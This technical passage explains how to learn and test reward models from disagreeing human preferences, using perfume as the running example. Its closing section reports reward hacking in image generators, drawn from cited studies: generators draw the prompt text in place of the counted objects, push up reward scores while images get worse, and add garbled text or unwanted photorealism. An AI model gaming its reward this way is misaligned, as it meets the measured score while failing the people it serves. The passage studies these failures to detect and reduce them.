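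Jadhav and colleagues tested this on two public datasets. PARA has 31,220 photographs and 438 raters, and LAPIS has 11,723 artworks and 567 raters. They predicted how 200 people in each dataset would rank pictures that were not among the ratings used to fit their weights:

| Average rank correlation with the person's ratings | No ratings | 10 ratings | 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, with other raters as a guide | 0.640 | 0.648 | 0.676 |
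| Photographs, person's ratings only | – | 0.325 | 0.606 |
| Artworks, with other raters as a guide | 0.421 | 0.532 | 0.627 |
| Artworks, person's ratings only | – | 0.265 | 0.554 |

A model fitted only to ten ratings from one person did much worse than a model of average taste that used none of that person's ratings. When the model started from other raters' ratings, adding the person's ten ratings helped substantially for artworks but barely for photographs. The benefit of 100 ratings was nearly twice as large for the 50 photograph raters who agreed least with everyone else (0.067) as for the main group (0.037).

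The method needs hundreds of people who have already rated similar items (219 for photographs and 367 for artworks). It models a new person's taste as a combination of these earlier raters' tastes, and Jadhav and colleagues acknowledge that it works least well for people unlike any earlier rater.

A developer must also decide whether personal weights may change sign. Some models let people care more or less about a quality but not value its opposite. This restriction suits faces, but in Higashi's tests it noticeably reduced predictive accuracy for 53% of artwork raters. Low agreement does not by itself mean that people value opposite things. Raters in a dataset of jokes agreed less than in any other dataset Higashi studied, yet letting weights change sign helped little.

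Raters who disagreed with the population about art were no more likely than others to disagree with it about fashion or landscapes. A company should therefore not assume that a customer with unusual taste in packaging will also have unusual taste in perfume.

Personal information other than ratings can also help. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tested a model that received a profile of each user's past reviews but none of their preference labels. On three datasets, it matched the best model fitted to each user's labels, which came from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* and infers a hidden description of the user. Reviews are unusually useful for predicting text because they show how someone writes, and a list of past perfume purchases may help less.

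*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) instead had a language model ask each participant 35 questions about their tastes, and reports that AI predicted individuals' ratings better than people did. A stated liking for forests can help predict someone's ratings of forest photographs even if they explain particular ratings as badly as the Swedish shoppers explained their choices of jam.

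### One product for everyone

A company that sells a single perfume still has to combine people's scores. Shirali and colleagues argue for averaging them. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores would not change how that group compares perfumes, so comparison data cannot reveal it. The constant also leaves the ranking by average unchanged, but it can change the ranking under many other rules.

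One of the rules that fails is to choose the product with the highest score in its worst-off group:

$$x^{*}=\arg\max_x\ \min_g\ r_g(x)$$

With the original values, the lowest score is −3 for the bold scent and 0.5 for the mild one, so the rule picks the mild scent. Adding 10 to all of the 40% group's scores leaves the model's predictions the same, but the lowest score becomes 2 for the bold scent and 0.5 for the mild one. The rule now picks the bold scent, although nobody's taste has changed. To use the rule, a developer needs ratings with a meaningful zero, such as the point at which someone would stop wearing the perfume.

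Even with such ratings, a small group can determine the choice. Suppose 99% of customers value perfume A at 5 and B at 1, while 1% value A at 0.9 and B at 1. The rule picks B, which leaves the 99% worse off by 4 points and the 1% better off by 0.1. This may be right if the 1% are allergic to A, but it seems wrong if they only mildly prefer B. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) looks for outcomes in which no group could do better without another doing worse. Both A and B meet that condition, so someone would still have to choose between them.

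The average also has a weakness, which is that it gives more influence to people who choose more consistently, even if they don't care more, because the Bradley-Terry model assigns them larger score differences. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of rule is partly a social decision, since a policymaker may want to give more weight to disadvantaged people.

To estimate the average, a developer must know which answers came from the same person. Two answers from each rater already help. Suppose the raters in the first example choose noisily, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. The 60% group would pick the bold scent 82% of the time and the other group 3% of the time, so the pooled share would be 50.2%. Ordinary fitting would treat the two scents as tied, although their mean values differ by $\bar\Delta=-0.5$. Shirali and colleagues add a term for the variance $V$ of the score difference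 across raters, which they estimate from the paired answers:

$$P(\text{bold}\succ\text{mild})\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

Here $V$ is 6. A mean difference of −0.5 predicts a share of 37.8% without the correction and 55.0% with it, which is closer to 50.2% but too high. The correction is approximate and works better when people's scores differ less. With more answers per person, the developer can fit a model to each person and use the models' average score as the reward.

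### Ties and contested items

*TODO* is one of several attempts to make use of answers that favour neither option. *TODO* (2024) notes that the standard loss for direct preference optimisation, which trains a system on people's choices without a separate reward model, cannot use ties. In a Bradley-Terry model, the easiest solution is to treat a tie as half a vote for each item:

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r_a-r_b)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r_b-r_a)$$

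This loss is lowest when the two scores are equal. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) used it for generated videos. Annotators marked each video as a pass or a fail, and the researchers treated any two passes as a tie, but not two fails, because one may be much worse than the other. Adding these ties hardly changed the reward model's accuracy (from 77.6% to 78.3%), but a video generator trained against it improved from 0.17 to 0.33 on a measure of motion quality. The ties seem to have stopped the model from giving a few acceptable videos extreme scores. However, no annotator had said that the videos were equally good, so the experiment doesn't show how best to use real "no preference" answers.

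Half-votes also make 100 raters with no preference look the same as 50 firm votes for each scent. A developer can keep them apart by making a tie a third possible outcome. With $\Delta=r_a-r_b$,

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu}, \qquad P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{\Delta/2}}{e^{\Delta/2}+e^{-\Delta/2}+\nu}$$

The parameter $\nu$ sets how readily people report a tie. Pairs of identical samples give an estimate of $\nu$, because their $\Delta$ is zero and their tie rate should be $\nu/(2+\nu)$. In the grapefruit juice test, the American tie rate of 24% would give $\nu=0.63$ and the Japanese rate of 9% would give 0.20. If raters split evenly between two scents but report far fewer ties than they do for identical samples, they probably have opposing preferences.

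Some developers avoid the problem by dropping contested items, which can make the majority look larger than it is. Suppose three randomly chosen people judge each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous results. With the firm 60/40 split, all three would choose the bold scent 21.6% of the time and the mild one 6.4%. The filter would discard 72% of the results, and the bold scent would win 77% of the rest instead of 60%.

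Unanimity is more useful if the developer asks one person of each type. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that they all prefer $a$ rather than all prefer $b$ are $e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$, where $\Delta_u$ is the score difference for type $u$. The developer can therefore estimate the sum of the score differences, and hence their average, from the unanimous answers. Shirali and colleagues tested this with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length chatbot conversations. A reward model trained on unanimous answers agreed with the true average 93.9% of the time, and one trained on pooled answers 89.6%.

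This approach requires knowing everyone's type in advance, and it wastes data. If the types in the bold-and-mild example were equally common, two raters of different types would agree only 20% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any method that trains a system directly on the choices can find the right average only by discarding the disagreements.

### Personal or shared models

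*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a shared reward model serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful qualifications, the shared model will keep giving the minority the wrong style. People who are in the minority on several qualities fare worst. Gârbacea claims that personal models would serve them better without harming anyone else, and cites improvements of 15–30% on a benchmark of personalised text.

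One objection to personal models is that each person supplies too little data. Gârbacea replies that methods that learn from other users need only a few examples, and the image results partly support this. Ten ratings improved predictions for artworks, but for photographs they added only 0.008 to the correlation, which would hardly justify asking every user for them. Whether a personal model is worthwhile seems to depend more on the product than on Gârbacea's general argument.

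*XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset in which 129 people rated art, fashion and landscapes, provides some evidence that preferences are stable enough to learn. When people rated images again, their two sets of ratings correlated at 0.57 to 0.59, while agreement between different people was only 0.19 to 0.24. The two statistics aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a substantial part of the disagreement came from lasting differences in taste. Higashi fitted personal weights to the same people, but the gain was small for art and landscapes and undetectable for fashion. A model's features can therefore fail to capture what people are responding to even when their preferences are stable enough to learn.

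The third objection is that a personal model may reinforce people's existing tastes. If a customer has rated five vanilla perfumes highly, the model will recommend a sixth, and the customer may never find out that they like smoke or leather. Each new vanilla rating then appears to confirm the model. Gârbacea acknowledges this risk, along with the danger that companies will use detailed profiles to manipulate people. The proposed remedies are to let users inspect and correct their profiles, to keep showing them some unfamiliar options, and to personalise only what mainly affects the user. Under that rule, a perfume's sweetness could vary between customers, but the same safety limits would apply to everyone.

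These remedies are plausible, but Gârbacea offers no experiment that shows they work. A fragrance maker could run a simple one by occasionally sending each customer a random sample, which would also give the model data outside the customer's usual favourites. With a shared model, on the other hand, people with unusual tastes may never receive a product that suits them. For something as harmless as perfume, a personalised model therefore seems the better choice, despite the risk of flattery.

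### Matching the method to the disagreement

Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting ordinary choices for most pairs, with repeats on a smaller subset. If that subset also includes a "no preference" option, it can show which kind of disagreement is present, and the method of fitting follows from that:

| What the subset shows | How to fit the model |
|---|---|
| Nearly as many ties as for identical samples | Make a tie a third outcome, and choose between the items on cost |
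| Few ties, and raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another | Pool the answers and recruit more raters |
| Lasting disagreement about how much a quality matters | Start with a shared model, and add personal weights only if they improve predictions on new items |
| Lasting disagreement about which end of a quality is better, with several products possible | Learn personal weights that can change sign, or separate types if people form clear groups |
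| The same disagreement, but only one product | Average the personal scores, and set a limit on how many people may find the product unacceptable |

By this rule, a company should sell both the bold and the mild scent if it can, and only the mild one if it can't. For real perfumes, it should begin with a shared model that also predicts how much people disagree, because Higashi found no detectable gain from personal weights in the odor data. That dataset had only 55 raters, and a few hundred people who each rated the same kind of blends at least ten times would be enough to test whether its size explains the result.

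## Testing the model against people

A fragrance maker can test a fitted reward model by having people rate new blends and comparing their ratings with the model's predictions. Ratings contain noise, so even a perfect model would not match them exactly. The fragrance maker therefore needs to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the best score any model could reach.

### How high a perfect model could score

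The 16 people in the DREAM validation rated the same 50 pairs twice, and their average ratings from the two sessions correlated at 0.74. Satarifard and colleagues treat this as the performance ceiling, but a perfect model could score higher, because its predictions would contain no noise, while the retest compares two noisy averages.

Suppose each session's average for a pair is a true value plus an error, and the errors in the two sessions are independent and equally large. The retest correlation $\rho$ is then the share of the variance that comes from the true values, and a perfect model's correlation with one session would be

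$$\sqrt{\rho}=\sqrt{0.74}\approx 0.86$$

Averaging $k$ sessions cancels some of the error. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the combined average:

$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For two sessions this is 0.85, so the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.85}$, or about 0.92. These ceilings are calculated assuming independent errors and have never been measured. If a contaminated vial misled people in both sessions, the formulas would include that shared error in the true value.

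The best ensemble scored 0.54 on these pairs, which is 73% of the supposed ceiling of 0.74 but only 59% of the 0.92 that a perfect model would have scored. It explained 29% of the variance between pairs, while a perfect model would have explained 85%. The results were similar on the challenge's 46 hidden pairs, where the ensembles scored 0.57 and 0.61. The two halves of the answers for those pairs correlated at 0.69, which implies a ceiling of about 0.90 for the full data. The models therefore have more room to improve than the published retest figures suggest.

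The ceiling is uncertain. With 50 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for a retest correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.58 to 0.84, so the ceiling for the average of both sessions could be anywhere from 0.86 to 0.96.

A correlation also doesn't show whether predictions are too high or too low overall. On the 50 new pairs, both ensembles had a typical error of 0.13, and the measured distances ran from 0.31 to 0.77. If the distances covered that range evenly, guessing their average every time would also give a typical error of 0.13. The ensembles put the pairs in a partly correct order, but their predicted distances may have been no more accurate than that constant guess. Satarifard and colleagues compared the models with randomly shuffled distances, which are an easier baseline to beat.

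### The same panel or a new one

The same 16 people took part in both sessions, so individual differences in how they smell things affected both sets of ratings. If several of them barely noticed a violet note, they missed it both times, and this counted as agreement in the retest correlation. A new panel might notice the note, so retesting one panel overstates how well its ratings would match another panel's.

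In the DREAM retest, noise made up 26% of the variance in one session's averages. Suppose that lasting differences between these 16 people and everyone else made up another 26% (an invented figure). The judgments that people share would then account for the remaining 48%, and a new panel of 16 would correlate with the first at 0.48, compared with 0.74 when the same panel is retested. A model that perfectly predicted the population's average judgment would correlate at 0.69 with one session's averages and at 0.74 with the average of both sessions.

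A developer can estimate agreement with new people by splitting the raters instead of the sessions. With 16 raters, the developer divides them at random into two groups of eight, correlates the groups' averages and uses the Spearman-Brown formula with $k=2$ to estimate the reliability of all 16. Repeating this for many random splits gives a steadier estimate, but it still covers only people recruited and questioned in the same way. In Huang and Sun's comparison, random halves of one collection's raters agreed much more closely than the two collections did with each other.

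Lee and colleagues screened the Principal Odor Map's panel for consistency, so ordinary customers would probably repeat their ratings less reliably than that panel did. A company should estimate the ceiling from the trained panel if it wants to reproduce that panel's descriptions, and from customers if it wants to predict what they like.

### Closer to the panel mean than the median panelist

For 53% of molecules, the Principal Odor Map's predictions were closer to the panel's mean ratings than the median panelist's ratings were. The median panelist for each molecule is the one who ranks in the middle for closeness to the panel mean.

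A randomly chosen panelist would beat the median panelist about half the time. With 323 molecules, the margin of error on the model's 53% is about 5 percentage points, so the result shows that the model was about as close to the panel mean as a typical panelist, but not that it was closer.

Even equality is easier to achieve than it sounds, because a person's ratings contain private perceptions and noise that a model trained on many people's labels largely averages out. In the earlier invented example, shared taste made up 0.3 of the variance in one rating, private taste 0.3 and noise 0.4. If each panelist rates a sample twice, the noise falls to 0.2, and one panelist's average correlates with the shared taste at

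$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.3+0.2}}\approx 0.61$$

A model would need to score only slightly above 0.61 to beat this panelist, although a perfect model would score 1. The average of two ordinary panelists would also beat this panelist, scoring 0.74.

Such a test can favour the panelists in two ways. They smelled the actual samples, including any impurities, while the model received only the named structure. Also, a panelist's ratings will correlate slightly better with the panel mean if the mean includes them. With 15 people and the same invented shares, the correlation would be 0.65 with the panelist's ratings included and 0.58 without them.

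It is more useful to estimate how many panelists the model is worth. Let $q$ be the model's correlation with the shared taste, which a developer can estimate by dividing its correlation with the panel mean by the ceiling for new raters. The size of panel whose average would be equally accurate is

$$n=\frac{q^2}{1-q^2}\cdot\frac{V_p+V_e}{V_s}$$

where $V_s$, $V_p$ and $V_e$ are the variances due to shared taste, private taste and noise. With the invented shares and two ratings per person, a model with $q=0.8$ is worth about three panelists. It would be a poor replacement for a panel of 15, whose average would score about 0.95.

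### New items, new raters and new molecules

The blends in a test set may be new combinations of ingredients from the training data, and the raters may be the same people who rated the training blends. Good results on such a test don't show how well the model will do with a new ingredient or a new customer.

The research behind Snitz's angle shows how much this matters. For *Predicting Odor Perceptual Similarity from Odor Structure*, the researchers had people compare 13 mixtures with one another. They used half of the 95 comparisons to choose the 21 most useful of their 1,433 structural measurements, then tested the choice on the other half. Nearly every mixture would have appeared in both halves. Here are the correlations from that test and from three others:

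| Test data | All 1,433 measurements | The 21 chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Other half of the comparisons, same 13 mixtures | – | 0.85 |
| Different mixtures, no shared ingredients within a pair | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Single molecules | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Single molecules that 84 people rated for a 1964 study | 0.60 | 0.49 |

The 0.85 is the least informative of these figures for predicting new smells. The 1964 data included 33 odorants that were absent from the other experiments, and there the chosen measurements did no better than the full set. The difference between 0.60 and 0.49 could be due to chance.

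A fragrance maker should run three separate tests. To test the model on new blends, it should hold out some blends and every comparison that involves them. To test it on new raters, it should hold out some people and all their ratings. To test it on new molecules, it has to hold out every blend that contains any of them.

The molecule test can leave little data for training. Suppose each pair in a dataset consists of two ten-ingredient mixtures with no ingredients in common. If the developer holds out a random 10% of the molecules, only about $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of the pairs will contain none of them, and the other 88% can't be used for training. It may be cheaper to train on the existing data and buy a few new molecules for the test.

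Researchers tested the Principal Odor Map on new molecules and with a new panel at the same time, without retraining it. This resembles real use, but if a model fails this kind of test, the developer can't tell which change caused the failure. The DREAM tests used new pairs and new people but familiar molecules.

Developers should also check whether a model relies on who made an item. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) predicted people's choices in three public collections of video comparisons using only the names of the two video generators. This method was right for 74.1% to 78.2% of the pairs and beat VideoReward, a reward model trained on human choices, in all three collections.

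In one of the collections, VideoReward overrated both generators that had appeared in its training data and underrated both that had not. For example, people preferred Sora's videos in 61.9% of comparisons, but VideoReward scored them higher in only 47.9%. With four generators, this pattern would arise by chance one time in eight, so it is only weak evidence. A fragrance maker whose star perfumer wins most tests could check for the same problem by measuring how well the perfumer's name alone predicts the winner, then testing the model on blends by a perfumer whose work is not in the training data.

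### Examining a correlation of 0.931

In September 2026, *Decoding Mixture Perception through Computational Modeling of Component Interactions* reported a correlation of 0.931 between predicted and rated similarity of mixtures. This figure is not directly comparable to the DREAM ensemble's 0.57, which comes from different data.

The new figure of 0.931 covers 381 pairs formed from 112 mixtures, with ratings from older publications. Two earlier methods scored 0.811 and 0.834 on the same pairs, which suggests that these pairs are much easier to predict than the DREAM pairs. It is therefore fairer to compare 0.931 with 0.834, the higher of the two earlier scores on these pairs.

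One possible reason is that the older data include comparisons of a mixture with itself. *Predicting Odor Perceptual Similarity from Odor Structure*, one of the cited sources, included 44 such comparisons among the 191 in its largest experiment. Any sensible model gives identical mixtures a distance of zero, so these comparisons raise the correlation without testing the model much. When the researchers removed them, the correlation for the simple angle fell from 0.76 to 0.49. Satarifard and colleagues also had people compare an odorant with itself, but left that pair out of their retest correlation.

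The older ratings were also unusually clean. Each was an average, taken over about 14 people in the largest experiment. The researchers had removed three people who did poorly on identical mixtures, and about 5% of the ratings in that experiment because a person's two answers differed by more than 70 points out of 100. They had diluted the ingredients to about equal strength, so these data can't be used to check the new model's weighting by concentration. The 0.931 is an average over ten random splits of the data, which don't test whether the model works on new molecules.

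Some of the paper's other figures cannot be right if they describe the same predictions. The paper reports an $R^2$, the share of variance that the predictions explain, of 0.942. But $R^2$ can never exceed the square of the correlation, and the correlation of 0.931 has a square of only 0.867. Averaging over ten divisions doesn't explain the difference, because if ten correlations average 0.931, their squares can average at most 0.91.

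The error figures for the two earlier methods are also inconsistent. The root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the mean absolute error on the same scale, because squaring gives large errors more weight. But the paper implies root-mean-square errors of 0.173 and 0.165 for these methods, with mean absolute errors of 0.352 and 0.224. The paper also counts 524 different molecules in its 112 mixtures, whereas the DREAM organisers found 168 in 731 mixtures.

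These may be reporting mistakes, and the model may still be an improvement. But until someone recalculates the scores from the individual predictions, the 0.931 is not good evidence that predicting mixture similarity is nearly solved. The recalculation should exclude identical pairs and include a separate test on new molecules.

### Changing the product and asking again

Even an accurate model may be a poor guide to what to change. If expensive beers contain more of some compound and reviewers favour expensive beers, a model will link the compound to liking, but adding it to a cheap beer might not make people like that beer more. The direct test is to make the change and see whether people like the result more.

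For *Predicting and improving complex beer flavor through machine learning*, Schreurs, Piampongsant and colleagues (2024) measured 226 chemical properties of 250 Belgian beers in 22 styles. They had a trained panel of 16 score the beers on 50 attributes and collected 180,000 reviews of the same beers from the website RateBeer. They fitted ten kinds of model to some of the beers to predict people's judgments from the chemistry, then tested the models on the rest. Gradient-boosted trees did best overall, explaining 67% of the variance in the reviewers' liking but only 9% of the variance in the panel's liking.

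An average of hundreds of reviews is less noisy than an average of 16 ratings, which probably explains part of the gap. The two groups also responded to different things. Liking correlated with price at 0.49 among the reviewers but only 0.19 among the panelists, who tasted blind. The two groups' liking scores correlated at only 0.29. The reviewers also gave non-alcoholic beers very low scores, so a model could gain accuracy just by detecting alcohol.

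The model's most important predictor was ethyl acetate, which smells fruity at low concentrations and of nail polish at high ones. Its level correlates with those of ethanol (0.72) and of esters in general (0.77), so the model could not show which of them people liked. Schreurs and colleagues therefore added ethyl acetate, ethanol, lactic acid and four related compounds to a blond ale. They raised each to near the top of the range for blond beers, adjusted for alcohol content.

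In blind tests, significantly more trained tasters preferred the altered beer than the original. The result was similar when the researchers altered the beer without adding ethanol, and when they did the same with a non-alcoholic beer. The model's predictions therefore also held for people other than the online reviewers whose reviews it was trained on.

Each test had only 20 or 13 tasters, so at least 15 of 20 or 11 of 13 had to prefer the same beer for the result to be significant at the 5% level. Three successes in a row make a fluke less likely. But a result of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true preference anywhere from 51% to 91%, so the experiments are better evidence that the additions helped than of how much they helped.

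The experiments don't show which compound mattered, because Schreurs and colleagues added the compounds together to avoid an unbalanced flavour. They also don't show that the model chose well. Tasters found the altered beers sweeter and fuller, and they might prefer any richer beer when sipping two side by side. A fragrance maker could check for this by preparing three versions of a blend: the original, one with the change the model recommends, and one with an equally noticeable change that the model predicts won't affect how much people like it. If the model chose well, people should prefer the recommended version to both of the others.

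Altering a sample in a known way can also show which flaws a reward model fails to detect. Li and colleagues cut videos into six segments and shuffled them, which left every frame intact but put events in the wrong order. In a sample of 45 pairs, people always judged the original's motion to be better. The best of nine reward models ranked the original higher in only 60.8% of 1,000 pairs. The models' rankings on existing tests did not predict which would do well on this one. A fragrance maker could similarly add a trace of a fishy amine to a good jasmine blend, confirm that people notice and dislike it, and check whether the model's predicted score falls.

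### Comparing two generators when people disagree

Developers can also judge a reward model by what it produces. They train two copies of a generator, each against a different reward model, and ask people which copy's outputs they prefer. If the preference is slight, this takes many comparisons. To detect a true preference share $p$ with a test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of success, the number needed is about

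$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

Detecting a 70 to 30 preference requires about 47 comparisons, a 60 to 40 preference about 190, and a 55 to 45 preference about 780. These figures assume that the comparisons are independent, which repeated judgments of the same outputs are not.

Li and colleagues ran such a test in October 2026. They trained one copy of a video generator against VideoReward, a second against a reward model that had learned only from artificially altered videos, and a third against VideoReward after further training on the altered videos. Each copy made a video for the same 80 prompts. Raters compared every pair of copies in three separate passes, which gave 240 decisions per pair:

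| Comparison | Preferred the first | Agreement between passes | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered videos only against VideoReward | 56.2% | 63.3% | 0.26 |
| Both kinds of data against VideoReward | 57.1% | 59.2% | 0.17 |
| Altered videos only against both kinds | 54.6% | 55.8% | 0.11 |

Overall, two passes agreed 59.4% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18. Two passes would agree about this often if each prompt split raters about 72 to 28, with the majority preferring one copy on some prompts and the other copy on the rest.

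Within a pass, the raters were much more consistent. Only 5 of the 240 sets of three choices (about 2%) formed a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Random choices would form a cycle 25% of the time. The raters seem to have had a definite order in mind, but the order changed between passes. Finding out whether that change reflects lasting differences in taste would require the same people to judge the same videos again.

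Three judgments of one prompt give less information than judgments of three prompts. With $k$ judgments per prompt and a kappa of $\kappa$, the equivalent number of independent comparisons is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(k-1)\kappa}$$

The 240 decisions in the second row of the table provide about as much information as 179 independent comparisons. A share of 57.1% would be significant if all 240 were independent, with a p-value of about 0.03, but with 179 the p-value rises to about 0.06. The other two results are weaker. Both new reward models did better than VideoReward, which is encouraging, but none of the three comparisons is convincing by itself.

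More raters would not have solved the problem, because with a kappa of 0.18, even unlimited judgments of the same 80 prompts would give only as much information as 80/0.18, or about 440, independent comparisons. Detecting a 55 to 45 preference would take about 780 prompts with one judgment each, or about 350 with three. A perfumer comparing two formula generators should likewise have people smell many different pairs of blends, and should use many raters so that a few people's tastes don't decide the result.

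### A checklist for published claims

Some of these checks need only the paper and a calculator:

| What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Target | The model predicts descriptions or similarity, but the claim is about liking |
| Difficulty of the items | Many pairs are identical or obviously different, and older methods also score highly |
| Sample size | The count includes repeated judgments of the same few items |
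| Averaging and exclusions | The researchers removed inconsistent raters, then generalised to ordinary customers |
| Noise ceiling | The authors treat a retest correlation as the limit, or use one panel's retest to represent everyone |
| Novelty of the test | The same mixtures, people or molecules appear in both training and test data |
| Simple baselines | There is no comparison with guessing the average, counting shared ingredients or knowing who made the item |
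| Comparison with people | The model beats one panelist, but the claim is that it can replace a panel |
| Arithmetic | $R^2$ exceeds the squared correlation, or the root-mean-square error is below the mean absolute error |
| Intervention | Nobody has made what the model recommends and compared it blind with both the original and an equally noticeable change |

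## Optimising against the model without losing what people like

A reward model that passes these tests can still fail when a search optimises against it. Over-optimisation occurs when the search raises the outputs' scores so far that people start to like them less. Researchers often call this "reward hacking" when the outputs exploit a particular flaw in the model.

### How a wider search can find worse products

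Suppose that a model's score for a blend equals how much people like it plus an error, and that both the liking and the error vary between blends with a standard deviation of 1. The search keeps the blend with the highest score, which is probably good but probably also has an error in its favour. On average, the winner among 100 blends scores about 3.5 points above the mean. Half of that is error, so people like the blend only about 1.8 points more than an average one. The winner among a million blends scores about 6.9 points above the mean, but people like it only about 3.4 points more than an average one.

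A wider search still finds better perfumes, though they fall short of the model's predictions. It can find worse ones if the model's errors are larger for unfamiliar blends. Suppose 1% of the candidates are unlike anything the panel has smelled. They are 1 point worse than average, and the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 4. A search of ten candidates usually includes none of them, and its winner is about 1.1 points better than average. A search of 10,000 includes about a hundred. The search picks one of these because its predicted score is about 9.3, compared with 5.4 for the highest-scoring familiar blend. People would like it 0.4 points less than an average blend, whereas they would have liked the familiar one 2.7 points more than average.

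A reward model makes more errors when raters disagree, because the average rating from a small panel includes noise and the panel members' individual tastes, and a flexible model partly learns both. Sparse sampling leaves large regions with no ratings to correct the model. Errors can also be systematic. If most of the sweet blends in the training data happened to be well made, the model may attribute their high ratings to sweetness, and a search guided by the model will keep adding more sweetness.

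### What went wrong with image generators

There is more evidence for images than for smells or tastes, because computers can produce thousands of images and people can judge them on a screen. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained a generator against a model that checked whether pictures matched prompts such as "six turtles". The generator learned to draw the wrong number of turtles and write something resembling the prompt above them. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) reported that long training against an aesthetic score made a generator produce very similar, high-scoring images.

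Newer generators and reward models have the same problem. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, trained Stable Diffusion 3 to score highly on PickScore, a reward model fitted to people's choices between generated images. The average score rose from 21.70 to 22.82, but expert evaluators judged the images to be of lower quality than before. PickScore and similar models tend to reward oversaturated colours. When the generator was instead rewarded for rendering text accurately, accuracy rose from 58% to 91%, but the pictures became less attractive.

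The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the generator departs from its original behaviour. In this case, PickScore rose only to 21.84 with the penalty, an eighth of the gain without it, and the images still looked worse. Mao and colleagues found the penalty's strength hard to set, because the penalty prevents improvement when it is strong and lets the generator exploit the reward model when it is weak.

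Their alternative was to retrain the reward model whenever the generated images scored higher on average than a set of good reference images, so that it rated the reference images higher. PickScore still reached 22.78, and 70% of the time evaluators preferred the quality of these images to that of images from ordinary PickScore training. Image quality was still worse than the original generator's, so some of the old bias remained.

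A reward based on DINO, a general vision model, worked better. Evaluators preferred the resulting images to the original generator's for aesthetics 72.4% of the time, and image quality and the match to the prompt also improved. Some of the improvement may have come from imitating another generator, Qwen-Image, which produced the reference images. But training directly on those images did less well, which suggests that imitation doesn't explain all of the improvement.

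*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for the artefacts. Preference training should make a generator produce its better images more often, but it can push the generator into producing images it could never have made before, and nothing ensures that these look right. Part of the training moves the generator away from rejected images without specifying where it should go. The researchers prove that this drift can happen under certain conditions, but not that it always does.

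The proposed remedy anchors the generator to the preferred images. On a toy problem, this raised a measure called StrictScore from 0.629 to 0.899. Adding ordinary training on the preferred examples had already raised it to 0.857, so a developer could get most of the benefit from the simpler method. A perfumer could similarly limit a search to modest changes to blends that people already like, but would miss anything truly new.

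Combining reward models can also help when their biases differ. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Follow-Your-Preference*, compared nine reward models for inpainting, the task of filling in a missing part of a picture. HPSv2, a model trained on 798,000 human preferences, gave higher scores to bright, detailed and vivid images, while PickScore had the opposite tendency. The researchers trained two generators on examples chosen by each reward model and by an ensemble that averaged the nine rankings. GPT-4 then scored the results on a benchmark called BrushBench:

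| Reward used to choose the training examples | BrushNet generator | FLUX.1 Fill generator |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 79.4 | 83.9 |
| HPSv2 | 79.9 | 84.7 |
| PickScore | 82.7 | 84.2 |
| Ensemble of nine | 82.2 | 84.6 |

BrushNet, which already produced vivid pictures, gained more from PickScore, while FLUX.1 Fill, which produced plainer ones, gained more from HPSv2. The ensemble came close to the better of the two reward models in both cases. But on a second benchmark, five single reward models beat the ensemble when used with FLUX.1 Fill. An ensemble therefore seems a sensible default if a developer doesn't know which biases matter, but it can't remove a bias that all its members share.

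### Five million votes and a checklist

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether more human data would solve the problem. Most of the researchers work at Arena, which runs a website where people compare and vote on the outputs of two unnamed models. They trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on about 5 million of these votes, covering more than 100 image generators, and then used it to train FLUX.2-dev, an image generator with 32 billion parameters.

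Training the generator on votes alone hardly improved it. An AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared its pictures with the original generator's on 1,000 prompts and preferred them 50.7% of the time. As training continued, the predicted reward kept rising, but the pictures left out more and more of what the prompts described. This can happen when a single score measures overall preference, because a more beautiful picture can score well even if an object is missing.

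Ban and colleagues therefore added a faithfulness score. A language model turned each of 10,000 training prompts into yes-or-no questions, about 18 on average, and a vision-language model answered them for each picture. For a round logo, for example, the questions included whether the picture was a logo and whether it was round. The score was the share of "yes" answers.

This brought back the missing objects, but the generator also began adding things the prompt had not requested. For example, when a prompt described toys that appeared only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator added a solid wooden horse to the table. The researchers added a third score that penalised unrequested content, but used it only for prompts that had to be followed strictly. Applying it to every prompt lowered the win rate from 64.2% to 60.5%, partly because the generator also removed harmless background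 detail.

Next, they examined 205 of the generator's failures and found two recurring exploits. It added garbled text to pictures, and it made them look like photographs even when the prompt specified another style. One prompt asked for a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow and received a realistic image. The researchers wrote detectors for both exploits and used them to adjust the preference score $z$:

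$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z,0)$$

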